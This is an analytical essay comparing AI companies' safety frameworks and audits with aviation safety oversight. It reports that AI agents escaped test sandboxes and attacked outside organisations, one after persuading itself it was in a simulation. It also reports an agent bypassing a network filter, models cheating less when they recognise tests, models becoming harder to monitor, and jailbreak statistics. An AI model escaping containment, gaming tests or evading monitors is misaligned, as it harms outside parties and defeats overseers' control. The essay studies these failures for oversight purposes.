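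Anthropic soon had to apply the narrower threshold. In its August Risk Report, it estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated that the figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold, compared with the 81-fold needed. Probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish these two figures.

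On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows for expected as well as observed acceleration.

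Anyone with an airline's figures can check whether it has breached an alert level, but Anthropic's threshold requires judgements about the baseline, the cause of any acceleration and the likely future trend. Zinner reports that, in a filing of 2 November, the company admitted it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. It is therefore sensible to let expectations count towards the threshold, but outsiders then cannot check the determination without seeing the forecasts.

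Version 3.4 was apparently still in force in mid-November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report on the company's compliance with its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

A Risk Report is the closest equivalent in Anthropic's policy to the papers for an airline's management review. It covers every publicly available model and any internal model whose risks significantly exceed those in the previous report. The cutoff date for this coverage is no more than 30 days before publication. For each model, Anthropic must present its evidence about capabilities and behaviour and discuss its safeguards and their effectiveness. It must then assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

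Anthropic publishes Risk Reports at least every six months, which is at least twice as often as SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The public should therefore not have to wait half a year for an analysis of such a model if it is released just after a Risk Report.

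In each report, Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report, decisions to use new models internally, and any Roadmap goals it missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on changes to the policy, including both revised thresholds. This section is useful because a reader who compared only the conclusions of successive reports might not notice that the tests used to reach them had changed.

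However, the policy allows Anthropic to depart from the safeguards it has described if it reports noteworthy deviations, usually in the next Risk Report. Anthropic should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Under the American aviation rule, an operator must correct a deficiency in its safety performance, not just disclose it.

The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide whether its risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust see the report afterwards, and they must approve it only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. This exception is well chosen, because a company can use that argument to justify doing almost anything its competitors do.

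The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the improvements Anthropic plans to make. The goals are public but not binding, and the company promises to grade its progress openly. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it could not achieve it.

Some completed goals are better evidence of reduced risk than others. By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had met one goal by launching ambitious security research projects and another by finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both were worth doing, but a company can launch a project or write a report without reducing any risk. Anthropic did, however, replace the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

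Another goal, with a more demanding test, was for Anthropic to have an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past its filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run against its biological weapons filters between April and September. The comparison measures how well Anthropic looks for weaknesses, and a developer that looks harder will usually learn more about whether its safeguards work.

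The timing mattered because Anthropic had included internal testing of this quality among the measures it planned to have in place at the automated research threshold. That plan covers its deployment safeguards in general, but the comparison covered only biological weapons filters, so completing the Roadmap goal does not by itself fulfil the plan.

### Reports of noncompliance and the procedural review

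Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can send reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to other recipients, who include at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company must investigate promptly, take proportionate corrective action if it confirms the breach, and record what it found.

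The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those Anthropic could not confirm, and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Unconfirmed reports are worth including because directors could learn more from five vague complaints about the same team than from one proven breach elsewhere. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that added channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. A researcher who isn't sure whether a skipped test counts as a breach may well be more willing to ask a question than to accuse a colleague.

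The alternative recipients matter because the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives complaints about it, and these roles could conflict. Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation, but Boeing's experience showed that employees may doubt such a promise. The number of reports and the time taken to resolve them would help outsiders judge whether people trust the channel. A count of zero could mean either that there were no problems or that people did not report them, which is also why an airline should be wary of a month without hazard reports.

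Besides relying on volunteers to find problems, Anthropic commits in its policy to regular internal reviews of how it is implementing the policy, but the policy doesn't set an interval or list what the reviewers must examine. Version 3.4 also keeps a clause from version 2 that provides for an outside organisation to check about once a year whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments. This review is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

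This is an outside audit of conformity, and Anthropic deserves some credit for describing it plainly. If a Risk Report contained a badly flawed argument that a filter would stop nearly all attacks, the reviewer could still confirm that experts drafted the report, colleagues commented on it, the right executives approved it and it came out on time. The reviewer would have no reason to record a finding, and the result would resemble the clean audit of the go-around training file.

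A procedural review can still catch serious failures, such as an executive approving a report before internal critics have seen it. It is also easier to do well, because the reviewer needs documents and interviews but not a deep understanding of biology or machine learning. The clause becomes a problem only if readers take a good result as evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic could publish the result, but Version 3.4 does not require it to.

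### The gaps Anthropic reported in October 2024

When Anthropic introduced version 2.0 of its safety framework, it published four ways it had fallen short of the first version. It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

Anthropic completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months. This reason is plausible because staff who must test everything every three months have less time to improve the tests. The three-day delay would have had little effect on safety, but a six-month interval could allow models to advance much further between evaluations.

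The developer had also replaced some placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests with ones it considered better. The old policy arguably required a policy update before such a change, so version 2.0 removed the ambiguity. This looks like a sensible fix to a badly written rule.

More seriously, some evaluations had not used basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step before answering, or taking several attempts and keeping the best one. Without these techniques, a test may understate what a determined user could get from the model. Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely, and began to track these omissions systematically.

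The last gap was that Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin set out in the first version. That version called for tests that would give a warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous capability, with a buffer of six times the effective compute. Anthropic said its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Version 2.0 dropped the specific figure.

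In three of the four cases Anthropic changed the rule, and in the fourth it changed its practice. The changes may have been justified, just as an airline that keeps missing an unworkable inspection date should reconsider the date. But after the revision Anthropic would pass a procedural audit it would previously have failed, even if its testing had not improved. Anthropic concluded from the exercise that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance.

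The missing buffer seems the most worrying of the three rule changes. Developers who cannot predict how close a model is to a dangerous capability have reason to be more cautious, for instance by applying safeguards earlier. Version 2.0 added some caution by requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. A reviewer would want to know whether this requirement provided as much protection as the buffer was meant to.

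Anthropic's published list does not record who found each gap or whether anyone checked later that the remedies had worked. ICAO expects an internal audit to make that later check. For the testing omissions, a later review could easily do this by counting how many evaluations still lacked the basic techniques.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

Anthropic changed its framework in October 2024 after an internal review. OpenAI had reason to revise its *Preparedness Framework* after its agents attacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, and Axios reported that August that the company would rewrite its safety rules. Whether the rewrite is a good response to the incident depends on the new requirements.

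The 2025 framework requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". The attack came from models under test, so a revision that addressed it would cover OpenAI's test environments and the point at which staff must stop a run. Stricter rules for releasing models to customers would not address it. OpenAI would then need to check that the new controls contained its agents, as an airline checks a repainted stop line after the winter.

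OpenAI's framework also has a clause relevant to the dispute over Anthropic's revision. It allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI adopted the clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0.

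### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this unconditional pledge. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, in The Indian Express, reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

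Anthropic's commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross the automated research threshold. If it has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

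Anthropic's pledge to delay still applies when it can pause without falling behind, or when everyone else is already being careful. Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in the case between these that worries people most, in which a close competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also been explicit in the policy that it may pause in other circumstances.

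In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that capability thresholds would persuade companies and governments to act together, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

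Governments had moved slowly, and one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future requirements loosely enough to meet them, but it argued that this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

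Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the careless developers would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. This argument is serious, and it is the only one of Anthropic's reasons that directly supports removing the pledge. Ambiguous tests had not made the old policy unworkable, because Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure.

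The argument depends on whether Anthropic's competitors would carry on, and on whether a weaker Anthropic would leave the world worse off. Both are hard to test, and the company has a large financial interest in the answers. That is a good reason for someone else to check its answers, though it does not make them wrong.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on. In thezvi's view, the damage extends beyond Anthropic's models because other developers and governments will find it harder to trust such commitments. In a second post, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

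Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the new approach, disputes that the old policy was ever that binding. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise it and had specifically warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get a different impression. One commenter quoted an earlier description of such commitments, under which a developer would delay "if needed" until its safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it would be odd if that had an unstated exception for cases in which competitors did not delay.

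A company that reserves the right to change a policy has not made an irrevocable promise. But the summary at the front of version 2.2 calls the policy a public commitment, and an employee deciding where to work could reasonably have taken it as one.

The change does not necessarily make Anthropic's models more dangerous. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not follow. If Anthropic would have gone ahead despite the pledge, removing it only made the company's intentions clearer. GovAI also values the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, although they rest largely on self-reporting. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

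The pledge seems to have had some effect at Anthropic. The company credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against biological weapons, because staff had to treat safeguards as launch requirements. The Roadmap is meant to provide the same pressure through public goals. That may work, but a team that misses a Roadmap goal has to explain itself, whereas under the old policy the company was not supposed to launch a model without the required safeguards.

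By November 2026, Anthropic was slowing the development and release of new models, though it had made no pledge that clearly required it to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models, delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models. Chief executive Dario Amodei described the six-week delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular risk.

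Defenders of version 3.0 can cite the pause as evidence that a company may act cautiously without binding itself in advance. The evidence is fairly good, since the company said the delays were costly and it had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks. But the same executives who chose the pause can end it, and the published policy does not set out what they must show first. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he hopes to formalise such steps over time. Until then, a procedural reviewer would have no rule to check these steps against.

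### What an airline cannot rewrite

An airline also revises its own rules, sometimes to make them less strict. Suppose its manual gives pilots 12 hours of rest before a duty period, while American regulations generally require at least 10. The airline may cut its own figure to 10 if it can manage the added risk of fatigue, but it cannot cut it to 9, even if a competitor does so without penalty. Because the regulation applies to both airlines, neither has to cut rest below the minimum to compete.

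This is the collective action problem that Anthropic describes, and aviation law addresses much of it. AI developers face weaker legal minimums. SB 53 requires a framework, an annual review and a published justification for material changes, but it lets each developer define its thresholds and choose its safeguards. The Code requires a framework to remain at least "state of the art", which is closer to a minimum standard. But developers set the state of the art, so if the leading companies all relaxed their safeguards, the standard could fall too.

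The airline must also put the revision through safety risk management, so staff would have to consider how shorter rest would affect fatigue before changing the manual. Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve a revision in consultation with the trust and the company to publish the differences. It does not require anyone to assess how the revision affects risk.

Such an assessment would have been useful in May 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework excluded sophisticated insiders (employees able to steal a model) from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. Anthropic put safeguards under that standard into effect the same month. It explained that the threats it had in mind involved large numbers of users getting past the filters, so theft by a few employees would not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but Anthropic gave this explanation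 just as it needed to meet the standard itself.

Regulators wrote aviation's minimum requirements over decades, in response to accidents, and equally specific ones would be difficult to write for AI. A law that copied the first version of Anthropic's policy would have fixed a three-month testing interval that Anthropic soon found counterproductive, and a safety buffer that nobody knew how to measure. Regulators can also be slow or lenient, as the FAA was with Boeing. These are good reasons to avoid detailed technical rules for now, but not to leave every requirement to the companies. A law could forbid developers from relaxing a safeguard because a competitor has done so, and require them to assess how any revision would change risk before it takes effect.

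Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate, with national regulation as one way to achieve this. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, and limits on the speed of development.

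## Whether frontier AI reviews test that safeguards work

A law requiring tests and audits, as Amodei proposes, would help only if the testers tried to defeat the safeguards. Developers already do some of this by attacking their own filters before releasing a model, paying outsiders to attack them, and giving government institutes access. But most of this testing is done for the release of a particular model. The periodic reviews mainly collect and interpret the results, and several of the worst failures of 2026 occurred in areas that neither the tests nor the reviews had covered.

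The word "safeguard" covers several different things. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They monitor for misuse or bad behaviour, often after it has happened. When they test a model, they may keep it in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from outside systems. A reviewer can't judge whether the sandbox works from good results for a classifier.

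### What each kind of review can establish

In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers. A system card is the document a developer releases with a model to describe the model's tests and behaviour. The table sorts these and the other instruments by the questions they can be used to answer.

| Instrument | Conformity | Effectiveness | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework assessment under the Code | Yes, as "adherence" | Only on a broad reading of "appropriate" | Yes |
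| Outside compliance review of Anthropic's policy | Yes | No | No |
| Risk Report | Partly, through the deviations it discloses | Yes, mostly from earlier test results | Yes |
| System card | Partly, by showing which tests took place | Yes, for one model at release | Partly, by rating what the model can do |
| Safeguard red-teaming | No | Yes, against the attacks people tried | No |
| Monitoring after release | Partly, if it covers employees | Partly, through the misuse it detects | Partly, by revealing new threats |

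Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to covering all three questions, but their answers may be poorly supported. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

A system card affects whether safeguards are adequate because the developer uses its results to decide how strong they need to be. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to work with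 outsiders to develop new tests of whether the model can replace those experts, and to do more evaluations run by people. If the existing tests understate what the model can do, its safeguards could pass all their own tests and still be too weak.

Monitoring after release provides evidence from real attackers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people responsible continually tested its safeguards. Monitoring caught each case, often after an earlier barrier had failed. But a failure rate cannot be calculated from these cases, because nobody knows how many other attackers went unnoticed.

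### A filter that was not running

Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons show why a developer needs both pre-release tests and periodic review. The company first released models with these classifiers in May 2025. According to The Next Web's article on the August Risk Report, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms contractors use to give feedback on Claude.

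Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic says that many of the vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with only basic technical skills. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could review flagged exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts.

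Anthropic released several models during those eleven months. Testers could have attacked the classifiers before each release, obtained accurate results and still missed the gap, because such tests show only whether a classifier catches a dangerous request when it runs. Periodic review is better suited to checking whether classifiers run everywhere they should, since that involves the whole organisation. But Anthropic's first periodic review missed the problem. The February Risk Report appeared while the gap was open and, as Anthropic now writes, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

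As with Boeing's missing removal records, an auditor who sampled the classifiers' logs would have found nothing wrong. To find the gap, the auditor would have needed to list every way people can reach a model and check each one for a working classifier.

Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything people had typed on the platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

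This was a serious attempt to measure the damage, and it supports Anthropic's view that the gap very probably did not increase real-world risk. The strength of that support depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed. Planting known dangerous transcripts among the harmless ones and counting how many the model flags is one way to estimate this.

Anthropic also changed its February rating of the risk from very low to low, and warned that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". An airline's evaluation of its own SMS is meant to produce similar findings about both the control and the review process. Anthropic would have done better to find the gap during its February review, but its willingness to reopen that review suggests that it doesn't treat its reports as a formality.

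### What the published tests found

In June 2026, Anthropic reported on internal and external red-teaming of the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In September, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so testers can compare the model's capabilities with what an ordinary user can get from it.

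The September result depends partly on what counts as critical. SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic had published a draft scale for jailbreak severity when it redeployed Fable 5 worldwide. Such a scale is useful because a jailbreak that gets one borderline answer matters much less than one that gets the model to answer anything. But finding no jailbreaks at the top of the scale doesn't rule out successful attacks of lower severity.

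Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for the September card itself. Government testers are more independent, and they have often found ways around safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with the American and British governments' AI testing bodies. These bodies found universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many kinds of forbidden request, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses.

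The UK AI Security Institute has also measured how much effort an attack takes. According to its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. That is a large improvement, but the attack still took specialists less than a working day, and the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

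OpenAI's framework requires a Safeguards Report before the company relies on its protections for a high-risk model. Outsiders see the results mostly in system cards. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave the UK institute details of its safeguards that an ordinary attacker would not have. The institute's testers found several ways past the model's own refusals. A separate monitor flagged the resulting answers in most cases, but one method got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card. OpenAI argued that a real attacker would have set off many warnings while developing the method and would eventually have lost the account. This is a good reason to combine filters with monitoring, though an attacker with many accounts would be harder to stop.

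thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded from the August report that the UK institute finds new jailbreaks much better than Anthropic's other methods do. If so, the Roadmap goal that Anthropic met in October is less reassuring than it first appears. An automated system could match everyone in the bug bounty and still find less than a few government specialists.

Safeguards also change after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because skilled attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Such a strict filter is easy to defend but of little use to biologists, and Anthropic later revised it. Tests run before the revision apply only to the stricter filter, so each change of this kind calls for new tests.

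The August report also gives results for Anthropic's monitoring of Claude inside the company. AI models review much of what internal agents do, and a second stage discards likely false alarms before people look at the rest. thezvi reports that this stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. A model that misbehaves repeatedly should still get caught if the stage discards genuine alarms at random, but might not if it consistently misses one kind of behaviour.

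A METR staff member also tested the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi first took this as good news, then noticed that it meant Anthropic already knew of worse ones. The test provided direct evidence of how well the monitoring works, which a record that it was in place would not have provided.

### Fifty release files and 300 attacks

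Suppose a developer's framework requires a safety officer to sign off on each release. The developer makes 50 releases in a year, counting small updates, and reviews the framework at the end of the year. The reviewer checks all 50 files, so there is no sampling error, and finds every signature.

The reviewer then turns to the biology classifier. Testers have made 300 attempts to get a dangerous answer past it, and none succeeded. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the classifier lets through a fraction p of such attempts, the chance that it blocks all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The reviewer wants the largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

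(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so p is about 3/n. For 300 attempts, p is about 1%, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence only that the classifier lets through at most about one in 100 attempts of this kind.

An attacker whose request is blocked can try again. If a safeguard fails only 1% of the time, someone who makes 69 independent attempts still has a 50% chance of getting an answer, and after 300 attempts the chance is about 95%. If users made 10,000 such attempts in a year, about 100 would succeed.

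To reduce the bound to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts, none of which got past the classifier. If one of the original 300 had succeeded, the bound would have risen to about 1.6%. The attempts must also test the classifier now in use. If staff retrained it in June, results from before June apply to an older version.

The 50 signatures do not change any of these figures. They may show that an officer saw the 1% bound and considered it acceptable, which is useful to know because somebody should make that decision. But reviewers who checked only the signatures would not learn about the bound.

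### Attackers who adapt and models that recognise tests

The 3/n bound applies only if the attempts are independent and resemble those the classifier will receive in use. Neither condition can be relied on when an attacker is determined.

If the 300 attempts were variations on ten ideas, and all variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers made only ten independent attempts, and the bound rises to about 26%. Attackers also learn from what failed rather than choosing ideas at random, and once they find a method that works, they can repeat it and share it. The safeguard's failure rate against that method might be close to 100%, even if its average failure rate across the testers' ideas is low.

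Anthropic's early tests of its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) illustrate how months of testing without a successful attack can be weaker evidence than they seem that a safeguard works. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype over two months, and none found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic opened a revised version to the public in February 2025, and within a week four participants had passed every level of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the revised version refused fewer harmless requests.

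Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets those first classifiers as a minimum standard of robustness for protection against known biological weapons. The company expects to keep its safeguards strong enough but offers no guarantee against attackers who continually adapt. Because attackers adapt, the number of hours experts need to break a safeguard is often more informative than a percentage, although the next group of experts may be faster.

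Another problem is that a model can recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores, even by cheating. As thezvi recounts, this version cheated significantly less on a set of impossible programming tasks when the instructions described them as a test for cheating. It often wrote in its reasoning that the test called for not cheating.

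A model's ability to recognise tests affects its own refusals more than it affects a separate classifier, which generally examines only the text. If the model recognised all 300 attempts as tests, the 1% bound would apply only to its behaviour in recognisable tests, not to ordinary use. Another 30,000 attempts of the same kind would not provide a bound for ordinary use either.

Testers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it suspects a test, but training can make that reasoning less reliable. Anthropic found that it had accidentally let the reasoning influence rewards in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A model rewarded this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks the error made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor. In September, the company reported that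 Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. It called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Researchers can also test their testing methods. In its Roadmap, Anthropic plans to try its alignment assessments, which examine how a model tends to behave, on models it has deliberately misaligned. If the assessors cannot find a fault their colleagues planted, a clean result for the real model is weak evidence that it has no such fault. Finding the planted fault would be encouraging but not conclusive, because it may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

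### What brought the 2026 failures to light

If reviews work, they should find at least some serious failures before an outsider does. The table covers three failures that became public in 2026.

| Failure | What did not work | What first revealed it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Containment of models under test | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack | Tighter sandboxes, network access and permissions |
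| Claude models entered the systems of three organisations, starting in April | A test environment that should not have been open to the internet | Anthropic's search of old transcripts, after OpenAI's disclosure | A new blocking classifier, wider monitoring and best practices for outside testers |
| Contractors used an improperly obtained key to reach Claude models, including Mythos Preview | Access control | An outside tip in April | Anthropic closed the route the same day |

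The Hugging Face attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Anthropic started searching its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. It found some in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the evaluations, and that an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. The incident was therefore not a failure of the usual classifiers, which were not running.

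The models still had their safety training, but it did not stop them. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes Anthropic's account of Mythos 5's reasoning. The model correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Researchers usually worry that a model will behave well because it suspects a test, but a similar belief led this model to behave badly.

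According to the same letter, nothing in Anthropic's response suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. This is a strong criticism of Anthropic's monitoring, but the company found the evidence within a day once it looked. It also reacted to another developer's incident, much as the Code intends.

A spot check would probably have missed all three incidents. thezvi counts 141,006 evaluation runs with unintended internet access. If each incident took up one run, a reviewer who read 300 runs at random would have had about a 0.6% chance of seeing any of them. Checking whether the environments could reach the internet would have taken much less work and would have revealed the problem before any model exploited it.

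Scheduled review also did little to uncover another failure described in the August report. An employee whose use of AI was not monitored started an agent that launched more unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed when the agent, apparently by accident, deleted other computing jobs.

Anthropic used its scheduled review to reconsider what the incidents meant. In the August report, it raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low. Raising the rating was a sensible response to learning that Anthropic had missed something, but ideally the review would have prevented the incidents.

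eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems. The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. These changes at least concern the control that failed.

The corrections made after the July escape did not prevent another. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The consequences were far smaller than in July, and the agent may have used a different route. Even so, an aviation auditor would treat a second escape within about ten weeks as a repeat finding and ask whether the first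 correction had dealt with the cause.

A framework review might not cover test environments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under European and Californian law, applies to OpenAI's released models. It applies to internally used models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. Agents that escape a test seem to fit that description, but a reviewer who started from the list of released models could easily miss them.

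Internal testing has also stopped a release. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This decision is better evidence that OpenAI's tests influence its decisions than completed sign-offs are.

The case also illustrates how public incidents give a biased picture. Outsiders hear about an attack on another company, but they may never hear about a fault that testers found and staff fixed. The three failures in the table therefore show that some large problems got through, but they can't show what share of problems the developers catch.

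Shelving a release also leaves the model inside the company, where it could still do harm in a badly isolated test. The finding came from testing one model before release. Periodic review was still needed to determine whether OpenAI's framework had called for the right tests and strong enough controls on internal use.

### Safety cases before training continues

Most of the tests described so far take place when a model is nearly ready, but the 2026 incidents showed that harm can come earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs continue.

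*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence, so that a critic can see which evidence the conclusion depends on.

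For a training run, the main claim might be that the model's agents cannot harm anyone outside the company before the next checkpoint, when staff save a copy of the model and examine it. One supporting claim would be that the agents cannot reach the internet. A configuration file would be weak evidence for this, and a week of failed attempts by skilled testers would be better. Another would be that monitoring can detect an escape within minutes. Staff could test this by staging escapes without warning the monitoring team and recording how long the team took to notice each one.

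If Anthropic had needed such a case for its cyber evaluations, someone would have had to produce evidence that the outside firm's environment was closed to the internet. Trying to connect to the internet from inside it would have exposed the mistake. The requirement would have helped less if that person had only cited the firm's assurance that the environment was isolated.

A safety case for training also goes out of date quickly. The model may gain new abilities during a run, so evidence from the first week may not hold in the sixth. The developer would have to decide in advance how much progress the case covers, and pause training to write a new one when the model reaches that point. If each pause takes weeks, staff will be under strong pressure to reuse the old case.

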